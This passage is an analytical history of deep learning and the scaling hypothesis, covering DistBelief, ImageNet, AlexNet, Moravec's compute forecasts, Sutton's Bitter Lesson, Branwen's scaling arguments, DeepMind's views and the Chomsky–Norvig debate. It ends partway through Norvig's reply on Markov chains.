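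*Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, by Dean, Corrado and colleagues, describes Google's DistBelief system. It divides a network among machines, which send each other only the values on links between machines. It also runs several copies of the whole network on different portions of the data. A separate group of machines stores the current weights. Each copy fetches these weights, computes corrections from a small batch of examples, sends them back and carries on without waiting for the other copies. The stored weights have therefore often changed by the time a copy's corrections arrive. Dean and colleagues had little theory to suggest this was safe, but it worked very well.

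The system sped up very large networks the most. A network with 1.7 billion parameters ran more than 12 times faster on 81 machines than on one. A speech network with 42 million parameters ran only 2.2 times faster on eight machines, and adding more slowed it down because the machines spent too long exchanging messages. Jeffrey Dean had earlier worked on very large n-gram models for translation with Brants, one of the two people who announced Google's trillion-word counts, so the groups working on n-gram models and neural networks overlapped.

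Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, used DistBelief to test whether a network could learn to detect faces from unlabelled images. Their network was an autoencoder, which learns to rebuild each picture from its own internal features, and it was penalized for using many features at once. It had nine layers and about a billion connections, while other large networks had around 10 million parameters. They trained it for three days on 1,000 machines, using one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos.

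The researchers then tested each unit on 37,000 pictures, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit they looked for the cut-off value that best separated the faces from everything else:

- The best unit was right for 81.7% of the pictures.
- Answering "no face" every time would be right for 64.8%.
- The best unit in the same network before training scored 67.0%.
- The best of 100,000 simple templates, cut from the training pictures, scored 74.0%.

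When Le and colleagues retrained the network without the pictures that contained faces, the best unit scored only 72.5%, so the original unit had learned from the faces in the videos. Another unit detected cat faces with 74.8% accuracy, on a test where always answering "no" would again score 64.8%.

These numbers are impressive for a network trained without labels. However, the researchers later used labels to choose the best unit and its cut-off on the same pictures they used for scoring, which slightly inflated the score. The network had learned a feature that correlated with faces, but it had not sorted the pictures into faces and other things.

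Le and colleagues also trained the network, which had a billion connections, to name objects in ImageNet. On a version with about 22,000 categories, the best earlier program was right 9.3% of the time. The network reached 13.6% when it started from random weights, and 15.8% with *pretraining*, which here meant learning from unlabelled pictures first. About two thirds of the improvement came without unlabelled data. On an older version with around 10,000 categories, the network needed pretraining to beat a program with hand-engineered features. It scored 16.1% without pretraining and 19.2% with it, compared with 16.7% for the program.

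### How Li's group built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li had not built ImageNet for neural networks. The idea came from an estimate by the vision scientist Irving Biederman that an average person recognizes about 30,000 kinds of object. Li took the categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and excluded verbs, adjectives and intangible nouns such as "truth", which left about 22,000 categories, from "ambulance" to "zucchini".

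Many of Fei-Fei Li's colleagues thought ImageNet was a mistake. In 2007, a mentor told her that she had taken the idea "way too far" and that the trick was to grow with her field instead of leaping far ahead of it. The work looked enormous, and people doubted that the learning programs of the time would benefit from so many pictures. Li later said that before ImageNet "people did not believe in data".

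To find pictures for each ImageNet category, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues typed its name and synonyms into several image search engines (*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). A search engine returns at most a thousand or so pictures per query, so they also searched for longer phrases, such as "whippet dog" for "whippet", and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Mechanical Turk then received batches of these pictures with a definition of the category and marked the ones that matched.

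Several workers voted on each picture, because people make mistakes and disagree. It might take five votes to settle whether a cat is a Burmese, but far fewer to settle whether it is a cat. So at least ten workers voted on a first sample from each category, and the group used their votes to decide how much agreement to require for the rest. When Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the contest's test images by hand, they found only five errors.

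The finished collection had 14 million pictures, but when Li presented it at a conference in 2009, it got only a poster session. To attract more interest, her group started the annual contest in 2010 with 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. The leading contest until then, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and fewer than 20,000 pictures that year.

### Two disappointing contests

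Programs that combined SVMs with hand-engineered features won in 2010 and 2011. The winning error rate fell from 28.2% to 25.8%, but this small gain is hard to interpret because the organizers had replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories. Li thought the 2010 winner was only slightly better than existing work. The number of teams fell from 11 to four, and Li began to wonder whether the critics had been right.

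Both contests had about the same number of training pictures, so the change between them doesn't show the effect of more data. But the field now had over 70 times as many pictures as PASCAL VOC, and the old methods had not suddenly become much better with them. If object recognition had a threshold of sufficient data, of the kind Halevy and colleagues described, these programs had still not reached it in 2012, when the best entry of this type had an error of 26.2%.

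### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition with a neural network now called AlexNet, which had an error rate of 15.3%. Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, was incredulous because she had thought of neural networks as "a dusty artifact" in a glass case. After Krizhevsky presented the result in Florence that October, Yann LeCun stood up and called it "proof" and a turning point in the history of computer vision.

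The winning figure slightly overstates how well a single network did. As Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton explain in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, it came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on all of ImageNet. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's pictures gave an error of 16.4%, and a single network had an error of 18.2%. The runner-up also averaged several classifiers, and a single network still beat it by eight percentage points.

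The 2010 contest allows a cleaner comparison, because its organizers later released the test labels. A single network had an error of 17.0% on that test, compared with 28.2% for the contest winner and 25.7% for the best program with hand-engineered features published since then. Changing the learning program removed a third of the errors that remained in that best program, without any new labelled pictures.

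AlexNet was the same kind of network that LeCun had built to read checks, but much larger. It had eight layers and 60 million parameters, compared with seven layers and 60,000 parameters in LeCun's 1998 network. Its input was the colour values of a 224-by-224-pixel picture, with no hand-engineered features.

The first five layers are convolutional. Each filter in the first layer is a block of 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, which the program applies to one patch of the picture after another to detect the same pattern wherever it appears. The layer's 96 filters need only about 35,000 weights in total. Training produced many filters that responded to edges at particular angles, and others that responded to blobs of colour. Researchers had previously spent years designing edge detectors by hand.

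The last three layers are fully connected, meaning each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. The final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

Krizhevsky and colleagues also compared pictures by the 4,096 values in the network's last layer before the output. Pictures with similar values usually showed the same kind of thing, such as elephants in many different poses, although their pixels were not similar. Learned features could therefore make the nearest-neighbour method much more useful, because they usually place pictures of the same kind of thing close together.

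### What was new in it

Several techniques made a network of this size practical.

A rectified unit outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. The slope is 1 for any positive sum, so corrections do not shrink as they do with S-shaped units. In a small test, a four-layer network with rectified units reached a 25% training error six times faster than one with S-shaped units. Krizhevsky and colleagues took the idea from earlier work and could not have experimented with such large networks without it.

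For each training example, dropout sets the output of each unit in two of the large layers to zero with a probability of one half. A unit therefore cannot rely on particular other units, and has to learn something that is useful alongside many different combinations of them. Dropout roughly doubled the training time, but without it the network *overfitted* substantially, doing much better on its training pictures than on new ones.

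The program trained on random crops of each picture and mirror images of those crops, up to 2,048 versions per picture, and it varied the colours. As with Cireşan's digits, people chose changes that did not affect the right answer.

AlexNet was too big for the 3 gigabytes of memory on one GPU, so Krizhevsky wrote software that put half of its units on each of two GPUs and let the GPUs communicate only at certain layers. Training took five to six days.

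The paper reports how much some design choices reduced the error. In this table, "first guess" counts an answer as wrong if the network's top choice is wrong, and "five guesses" is the contest's measure.

| Design choice | First guess | Five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping any one of the middle layers | about 2 points | not given |
| Two GPUs, with twice as many filters in most convolutional layers | 1.7 | 1.2 |
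| Averaging the predictions for ten crops of each test picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Scaling down a unit's output when related units are also active | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Varying the colours of training pictures | over 1 | not given |
| Overlapping the areas that the network summarizes between layers | 0.4 | 0.3 |

### How much of the result was due to size?

On the 2010 test, AlexNet's first guess was wrong 8.2 percentage points less often than that of the best earlier program. No single choice in the table accounts for more than about a quarter of this improvement. The effects can't simply be added together, because the researchers measured each one with the others still in place.

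Krizhevsky and colleagues tested the effect of size directly only once in the paper, by comparing a network trained on one GPU with a larger one trained on two. The smaller network had half as many filters in most of its convolutional layers, and its error rate was just 1.7 points higher. This probably understates the effect of size, since the smaller network kept its largest layers at full size and had nearly as many parameters. They did not try a network as small as LeCun's on the same pictures, so they did not measure the effect of a thousandfold increase in parameters.

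The middle layers show why the number of parameters can be a misleading measure of a network's size. Removing one of them lowers accuracy by about two points, yet by the layer sizes in the paper, all five convolutional layers together have only about 2.3 million of the 60 million weights. The third layer has about 885,000 weights and uses each of them at 169 positions, which takes some 150 million multiplications per picture. One of the fully connected layers has 16.8 million weights but uses each only once. Removing a middle layer therefore reduces the network's computation considerably but hardly changes its number of parameters.

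Google's network is even stronger evidence that size alone was not enough. Le and colleagues built it with a billion connections, and its first guess was right 19.2% of the time on the ImageNet collection with around 10,000 categories. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet on the same collection and reached 32.6%. That version would have had about a tenth as many parameters, even counting the extra outputs for so many categories. The networks differed in many ways, but it probably mattered a lot that Google's network had separate weights for each part of the picture, so it had to learn to detect an edge separately in every place. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which uses the same weights across the picture and so can learn to detect an edge once, from every part of every picture.

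Krizhevsky and colleagues let their network learn its own features, but they still designed the structure in which it learned them. They wrote that even ImageNet was too small to specify the task fully, so the network needed "lots of prior knowledge" to make up for the missing data. Convolution supplied some of this knowledge by building in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears.

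Larger networks also needed more data. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* points out that a network with 60 million parameters quickly memorizes a collection of about 10,000 pictures. AlexNet overfitted even with 1.2 million pictures when it was trained without dropout or altered pictures. A larger network trained on PASCAL VOC might well have been useless. In the comments on Understanding AI, one reader argued that the sceptics had therefore been right about each component and that only the combination worked. This is fair for large networks without much data and for large datasets with the old methods, but it goes too far for neural networks in general, because LeCun's check reader had worked well for years.

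Sutskever told the podcaster Lex Fridman in a 2020 interview that researchers had lacked large amounts of labelled data and compute, and that they had also needed conviction, the belief that the combination would work. The history of ImageNet gives the point about conviction some support, since other teams had the same pictures for two years and could have bought the same graphics cards. But conviction is easy to praise after a success, and people who were equally convinced of ideas that failed are rarely asked about it. Also, not all the ideas dated from the 1980s, since rectified units and dropout were very recent.

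Krizhevsky and colleagues expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Their results had improved whenever they made the network larger or trained it longer, and they noted that it was still many orders of magnitude smaller than the part of the human brain that recognizes objects. Most teams in the 2013 contest switched to deep convolutional networks. The winning error was 11.7% that year and only a little over half that in 2014. The contest's training pictures had not changed since 2012, so these gains did not come from bigger datasets. The GoogLeNet team, which won in 2014, had made its network deeper and wider, but it had also invented a new arrangement of layers that made this possible.

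## The scaling hypothesis and its strong and weak forms

The scaling hypothesis is a prediction about intelligence as a whole, similar to the one Krizhevsky and colleagues made only about recognizing pictures. Its oldest part comes from robotics, where Hans Moravec began trying in the 1970s to work out how fast a computer must be to do what a brain does.

### Moravec's forecasts from hardware

In the early 1970s Moravec was writing programs that judged distance from pairs of pictures. His computer ran just under a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), far too slow for the job. His adviser, John McCarthy, held that such computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he concluded the opposite, because a computer that could not keep up with one pair of eyes was far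 from matching a whole nervous system.

The best-known version of the estimate, in Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), starts with the retina. This layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye does a job that robot vision programs also do.

1. The retina reports edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each report, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS.
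3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Computing was getting cheaper so quickly that Moravec expected cheap machines to have this much power in the 2020s.

The third step is the weakest, because the rest of the brain may not work like the retina. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg counted connections in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. Moravec's own figure had also risen a hundredfold since the 1970s. But if the price of computing halves every year, as Moravec assumed in the same exchange, a hundredfold error moves the predicted date by less than seven years.

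Some early predicted dates were badly wrong. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, thought electronics could close the gap in ten years. In the 1970s he had hoped for an effort on the scale of the Apollo program, but it never came.

Moravec's figures could also explain AI's slow progress without assuming that the field lacked ideas. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became about 100,000 times more powerful, but AI programs still ran at about 1 MIPS because research groups had less to spend on each computer. He thought the field had "marked time" for 30 years and would now speed up.

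The economist Robin Hanson was less sure. Moravec's examples of progress were chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, and Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need fast computers. Those researchers had chosen problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and a faster computer might not help with those. Moravec replied that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs terabytes of knowledge as well as fast computers. He hoped to supply the knowledge by building robots in stages, roughly as evolution had built brains. This was a weak answer in 1998, and the web later provided a much easier source of knowledge than robots did.

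Moravec thought AI would need more than computing power. In a rough model, he estimated that 1,000 researchers would have fast enough computers after 20 years, while ten researchers who each spent $10 million a year on supercomputers would have them after 14. He still preferred the larger group, because ten people could not try out enough ideas. He also thought designs more specialized than neural networks were much better for robots.

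### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton is a pioneer of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) used the point about hardware to advise researchers. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that can use more computation had outperformed other methods by a large margin.

Sutton's explanation is that research projects are short. A researcher's computer hardly changes over a few years, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build human knowledge into it. Over a longer period, computing becomes so much cheaper that a simpler program designed to use more of it overtakes the one built on human knowledge. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers like to build their own understanding into programs, but then see programs without it perform better.

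In chess, programs based on massive search beat programs based on human strategy, and the same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-engineered features. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only search and learning, because the contents of minds, such as ideas about space or other people, are too complex for anyone to write down. Halevy and colleagues had also given up on elegant theories, but they still wanted programs to represent text by its words, whereas Sutton wanted programs to find their own representations.

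Sutton's examples are less clear-cut than he made them sound. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second, but Moravec notes that it also had scoring rules that its programmers had tuned with grandmasters and a database of openings and endings. Sutton wrote that modern vision networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Those notions are also human knowledge, and Krizhevsky and colleagues had thought their network needed a lot of such knowledge.

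Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *From AGI to ASI*. They write that adding computing power to brute-force search fails on nearly every realistic problem, including chess, and that the real gains come from searching more efficiently. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that checks every line of play needs about 35 times as much computing to look one move further ahead. A computer a thousand times faster would let it look only about two moves further.

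This does not refute Sutton, who never wrote that AI had all the ideas it needed. Researchers still have to find methods that make good use of more computing. "The Bitter Lesson" is advice about which ideas to look for. It is therefore a weaker claim than the scaling hypothesis, although supporters of the hypothesis often appeal to it.

### From advice to a theory of intelligence

Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet, later co-founded the AI company OpenAI. In the summer of 2019 he said of neural networks, "Give it the compute, give it the data, and it will do amazing things." His colleagues had just seen something similar with the video game Dota 2. Wojciech Zaremba, another founder, recalled that people had said existing reinforcement learning had no chance at the game, and were then surprised by how well it worked at a large enough scale.

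*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Branwen, 2020) quotes both of them. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, wrote it just after seeing the results of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. It defines the scaling hypothesis as the idea that intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms" applied to varied experience on a scale that was then out of reach.

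Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations by Branwen's figures, which would take a computer with the power Moravec estimated for a brain about 100 years. Moravec had foreseen part of the solution, which was to train a program once on a much larger machine, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, and then copy it to as many robots as people wanted. A machine with 1,000 times the brain's estimated power could have trained GPT-3 in about five weeks.

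Branwen distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the *strong form*, researchers need to find one design that keeps working as it grows, such as convolution or self-attention, the method by which GPT-3 relates each word to the words before it. Then they can simply train ever larger networks. They don't have to build in logic or planning, because with enough varied data, learning such abilities becomes the easiest way to reduce the loss. Branwen compared this to the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up version of other primates' brains.

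Under the *weak form*, researchers must invent several components before scaling them up. Branwen attributed this view to DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, and especially to its co-founder Demis Hassabis. In Branwen's account, DeepMind planned to reproduce a mammal's brain one module at a time, using large computers as "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms". Each module could grow once invented, so a system as intelligent as a rat would only need to be larger to match a person.

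Both forms require a lot of computing and at least one good idea, but they differ on how many ideas are still missing. If the strong form is right, a larger model can acquire abilities that nobody planned, whereas the weak form implies that an ability should appear when somebody invents the component for it, with few surprises until the components are combined.

The choice between the two forms also affects how a company should spend its money. Branwen thought OpenAI was betting on the strong form because it could never beat the much richer DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach. He believed OpenAI had set up a for-profit company to pay for the computing, and he named Dario Amodei, then a leading researcher there, as another believer. Branwen was an outsider to both companies, but the size of GPT-3 makes his reading of OpenAI plausible.

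### Why predicting text might require understanding

GPT-3 learned only to predict the next piece of text, and it is not obvious why that should produce intelligence. The pretraining thesis, as Branwen calls it, is that it can, because people's writing depends on logic, on cause and effect and on what happened earlier. A program can predict text to some extent by learning which words are common, but to predict as well as possible it has to learn these dependencies too.

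The argument relies on measuring the loss in bits per character. If a model gives the correct next character a probability of *p*, its loss on that character is −log₂ *p*. The loss is 8 bits if the model gives 256 characters equal probability, 1 bit if it gives the correct character a probability of 1/2, and zero if it gives the correct character a probability of 1.

Branwen describes how a model might improve during training. The numbers are illustrations based on his experience with small networks.

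| Loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned | What is still wrong with its text |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing | It is random characters |
| About 5 | "e" is more common than "z", and spaces come every five letters or so | It contains few real words |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, punctuation and plurals | It makes no sense |
| Under 3 | Which words go together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" | The words are in no sensible order |
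| About 2 | How a word like "after" works in a sentence | It may put Washington's presidency after Jefferson's |
| 1 to 2 | Pronouns and styles of writing | Somebody is alive, then dead ten sentences later |
| About 0.7 | Whatever human readers use to predict text | Little that a reader would notice |

Each stage leaves the model with harder mistakes to remove. Branwen expects n-gram models to fall behind at about 2 bits per character because they cannot, for example, reliably close a bracket opened many words earlier. This number is clearly too high, since he also cites a 1996 result in which an n-gram model reached 1.46 bits. But that result strengthens his main point. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess the next letter in English text and estimated its information content at 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character. The n-gram model, a table of letter sequences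 with no understanding of the text, was less than 0.2 bits above the upper end of this human range.

Branwen uses a pronoun to show how a small difference in prediction loss can reflect a large difference in ability. Any reader would notice if "she" were replaced with "he" in the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that has learned nothing about names and pronouns gives each word a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. If the model has learned that Janelle is a woman's name, the loss is close to zero. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the difference is about 0.014 bits per character. It would be smaller still in ordinary text, where such choices are less frequent.

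Mistakes of reasoning are even rarer. A model might predict that ice cream in a freezer will "melt", or treat a dead character as alive, and Branwen estimates that such errors add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the loss. He therefore thinks that the last small reductions in loss require the most intelligence. He compares this to everyday decisions, nearly all of which most people handle equally well, although one bad choice among millions can send someone to prison.

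Branwen's conclusion depends on the model matching people on every passage, but the numbers in the argument are averages. If a model could predict every passage as well as a person, including answers to new questions about ice cream or mathematics, it would be hard to say what it failed to understand. An average loss of 0.7 bits would not prove that a model had reached this point. A model can save 1 bit either by learning what kind of name Janelle is or by memorizing part of a famous speech, so it could match the human average by remembering far more names and quotations than anybody does, while still reasoning worse.

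### Branwen's doubts about the argument

Branwen called the pretraining thesis "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing, because it felt like a magic trick. Researchers already knew of methods that solve AI in theory but are useless in practice. AIXI, for instance, is an idealized mathematical agent that no computer can run, because it considers every computable explanation of what it observes. Similarly, a low enough loss might require intelligence, but no real network might ever reach that loss.

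One serious worry was that training would need more text than exists. In the pronoun example, the skill improves predictions only slightly, so the corrections that teach it are small and infrequent, and the model receives far more corrections about everything else. A model might need countless petabytes of text before the rare passages that depend on logic had much effect.

Training might also stall on surface patterns. There is always another name or phrase to memorize, and each one reduces the loss a little, so a network could keep memorizing them without learning to reason. Or the necessary network might be impossibly large, or the design might have a flaw that more data could not fix. Branwen estimated that predicting text as well as a person would take about 2.2 million times as much compute as GPT-3, a rough extrapolation that he himself called irresponsible. At 2020 prices, this would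 have cost around $10 trillion.

### Why a large network might stop memorizing

To answer the worry about surface patterns, Branwen had to explain why networks would learn general rules. Halevy and colleagues had thought that a program with enough examples could rely largely on memory. Branwen expected almost the opposite, that with enough varied examples memorizing would become too difficult.

Branwen uses addition as an example. He guesses that a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for the general method. There are 10,000 ways to add two numbers between 0 and 99, so a network that sees only small numbers might as well memorize the answers. There are 100 million ways to add two numbers between 0 and 9,999, but the method of adding digits and carrying is no longer than before. As the training text includes more and larger sums, a network that memorizes has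 to use more of its parameters to store them. At some point it can predict better by learning to add, and the change could be sudden. Halevy and colleagues also expected a threshold, but theirs was the point where stored examples become good enough, rather than the point where storing them stops working.

He also had to explain why training would find the general method, since a network with billions of parameters can represent many bad solutions. He suggests that a large network contains a vast number of smaller models. Many of them have memorized accidents in the data, but they make different mistakes, which cancel out when the network combines the models, leaving the simple pattern they share. Krizhevsky and colleagues had reduced their error in much the same way by averaging the predictions of seven networks. Small models and small datasets benefit less, because memorized answers and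 superficial clues are quickest to learn, and training ends before anything better replaces them.

The counting in the addition example is sound, but much of the rest is conjecture. Nobody had shown that one network works like an average of many smaller ones, or that this explains why large networks generalize. Branwen says that researchers heavily debate these questions and that his answer mixes several theories. He also suggests that GPT-2 was too small, or trained too briefly, to acquire the general learning ability that GPT-3 showed. This explanation fits his account, but he worked it out afterwards, and it gives no way to calculate how large the next network must be.

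There was better evidence that variety matters. In experiments with simple video games, programs trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to cope with levels they had never seen. We would expect this if variety makes memorizing harder, but the experiments did not test the idea about smaller models inside a large one.

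### A sceptic changes his mind

Branwen had not always believed in scaling. When he became interested in AI in 2004, the forecasts of people like Moravec struck him as numerology. Nobody then had a general learning method that would obviously improve with more computing, and he saw no reason to expect one to appear just because computers had become powerful enough.

The hypothesis seemed more plausible to Branwen every year after 2010, but he still had doubts in early 2020. Large language models from several companies other than OpenAI had made him think the gains were slowing, and he expected that by about 100 billion parameters, further scaling would be hard to justify. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size and improved about as much as OpenAI's formulas had predicted. It could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen wrote that he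 had been wrong and the hypothesis's believers had been right.

GPT-3 was good evidence against Branwen's specific earlier doubts, since neither the supply of text nor the design of the network had stopped the improvement yet. It was much weaker evidence that the improvement would lead to general intelligence. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted numerically when such abilities would appear, or who could tell what a larger model would learn. He praised a few "diehard connectionists" (believers in neural networks) for foreseeing the progress. His list includes Moravec, although Moravec preferred more specialized designs in 1998.

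Two years later Branwen (2022), in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, found that improvement had continued and that DeepMind and Google were now giving priority to scaling as well. He made a series of predictions and later added notes on how they had turned out. Several of them concerned weaknesses that he expected to disappear as networks grew:

- He expected the largest vision networks to stop falling for *adversarial examples*, pictures with tiny changes that make a network give the wrong answer. In 2025 he noted that this was unproven and that researchers had largely dropped the subject.
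- He thought that networks without self-attention might do just as well at a large enough scale. They were surprisingly competitive in research but remained worse, and companies did not use them.
- He expected models to become able to go on learning during use, without special methods. He later wrote that research strongly supported this but that nobody yet did it in practice.

His most important mistake, he said, was expecting the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. The success of ChatGPT changed their minds.

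One of Branwen's more tentative guesses, that mathematics might be about to fall to AI, did very well. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could list an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts. But Branwen had expected larger models to work together with methods such as step-by-step reasoning and searching through possible proofs, so the success of his guess does not favour the strong form over the weak one.

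### What DeepMind's founders said themselves

Branwen was confident that Hassabis held the weak form but unsure about Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, gave 2025 as the most likely year for human-level AI, with an average of 2028 and a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. In the same post, Legg said that learning more neuroscience had helped clarify his thinking, which fits Branwen's picture of DeepMind as a company that took its ideas from the brain.

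Legg had also explained that faster computers would help by letting researchers search through more possible programs and by making less efficient programs good enough to use. This is very close to the weak form, because the computing helps people find the right algorithm. At the end of 2011 Legg kept his forecast and added that within eight years he expected an impressive early system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of them learned. That prediction is as close to the strong form as to the weak one.

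Later statements also give some support to both the strong and weak forms. In *General Purpose Learning Machines*, Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman (2015) expected "a whole lot more progress" from machine learning, which is consistent with either form. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, Legg still expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2028, and discussed what new architectures it would need.

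Hassabis has said that AGI requires new science, which is the weak form of the hypothesis. Yet in April 2026 he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). The two statements are compatible if researchers need the computing power to test their ideas. In 2020 Branwen thought that DeepMind expected its approach to take another decade or two of steady work, but in October 2026 Hassabis expected a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind within two to three years.

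Hassabis, Legg and James Manyika, a Google executive, wrote in September 2026 that AI systems still failed at some basic tasks but that they expected "those gaps to be closed soon". Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Legg thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived.

Legg also co-wrote the 14-author paper "From AGI to ASI", which has the most direct statement on the question. Genewein and colleagues describe the usual recipe in 2026 as pretraining a large network on human data, adjusting it in several further stages and giving it extra computing time when it answers. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that this is not enough for human-level AGI. They think AGI also requires a much larger working memory, better decisions in changing environments, and the ability to keep learning during use, which Branwen had expected to come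 without special methods.

Branwen was right that DeepMind's leaders thought important pieces were missing, but his picture of a company building a brain module by module no longer describes DeepMind. Genewein and colleagues call the missing pieces "evolutions" of the current approach, and use "paradigm shifts" only for completely new designs or ways of training. They expect that reaching AGI will require some of these evolutions, and think researchers are most likely to turn to new paradigms if the evolutions stop producing gains.

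## The case that new concepts were needed

DeepMind's founders thought AI still lacked some components, but around 2010 many researchers thought it lacked far more. They had two complaints, which people often mix up. The first was that a program can predict language well without helping anyone understand how language or the mind works. The second was that more data and computing would not make a program as generally intelligent as a person. If a huge neural network could do everything a person can do, the second complaint would be wrong, but people might still not understand how the network did it.

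### Chomsky on prediction and explanation

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the best-known complaint about explanation in 2011, on a panel for MIT's 150th anniversary. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who was moderating, asked about the growing use of statistics learned from huge amounts of data. According to the transcript in MIT's *Brains, Minds and Machines*, Chomsky replied that there had been "some successes, but a lot of failures".

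The successful uses of statistics that Chomsky knew of also relied on facts about language. One example was finding where words begin and end in continuous speech. In 1955 he had suggested checking how predictable the next sound is. Few sounds can follow the first half of "elephant", but almost anything can follow the whole word, so a sudden drop in predictability should mark the end of a word. Charles Yang later showed that in English this method mostly finds syllables rather than words. It works much better if the program also assumes that every word has a peak of pitch or stress.

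Chomsky said that other researchers ignored the structure of language and succeeded only at "approximating unanalyzed data". He compared this to studying bees by filming them. With enough film and statistics, a computer could predict a swarm's next movements better than any bee scientist, but bee scientists wouldn't care, because they want to know why bees behave as they do. Chomsky knew of no other science that counted such predictions as success.

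Chomsky repeated the point the next year in an interview that Katz published as *Noam Chomsky on Where Artificial Intelligence Went Wrong* (2012). He said that more data and better statistics could approximate everything in the *Wall Street Journal*'s archives ever more closely, "but you learn nothing about the language". He also criticized older, rule-based AI, which he thought had tried to reproduce abilities that people barely understood.

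At MIT, Chomsky illustrated the kind of explanation he wanted with the question "Can eagles that fly swim?" The question is whether the eagles can swim, so "can" goes with "swim", even though "fly" is closer. Picking the nearest verb would be a simpler calculation than working out the structure of the sentence, yet Chomsky said that all languages use structure to make such connections. A program trained on enough text might connect "can" with the right verb, but that would not explain why no language uses the simpler rule.

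Chomsky's own explanation was that the part of the mind that handles grammar has no word order at all, and people add order only when they speak or sign. Whether or not this is right, nobody could have got it from a table of word counts. He cited experiments by a group in Milan with invented languages. The brain's language areas responded normally when a language followed the usual principles of grammar, but not when it broke them, for example by always putting "not" third in the sentence.

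### Norvig's reply

Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, answered with the essay *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. He sorted Chomsky's objections into five points:

| Chomsky's view, as Norvig understood it | Norvig's answer |
|---|---|
| Engineering success is irrelevant to science. | It is evidence, though not proof, that a model is right. |
| Describing facts accurately is like collecting butterflies, and science needs principles. | Science needs both, and scientists have mostly gathered facts. |
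| Nobody can understand a statistical model. | Nobody can read billions of parameters, but people can study where a model fails and how it improves with data. |
| People do not choose words by looking up probabilities in a table. | They don't, but a better probabilistic model could include grammar and meaning. |
| Statistical models provably cannot learn language, so language must be innate. | The proof is about a different task from the one a child faces. |

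To support his second answer, Norvig looked through an issue of *Science*, an issue of *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science. He judged that all of this research was more about describing the world accurately than about insight. This is weak evidence, as Norvig partly admitted, because he was the only judge and had taken a side in the argument.

The fourth answer matters most for AI. Chomsky's objection dates from 1957 and concerns *Markov chains*, programs that predict each word from a fixed number of previous words, as n-gram models do. Take these two sentences:

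- I never, ever, ever, ever fiddle around with electrical equipment.
- She never, ever, ever, ever fiddles around with electrical equipment.

When a program that remembers only the last two words reaches the verb, it has only "ever, ever". It has no record of whether the subject was "I" or "she", so it cannot choose between "fiddle" and "fiddles". A longer memory helps only until the sentence has more "evers" than the memory can hold, and it makes the table of probabilities far larger.

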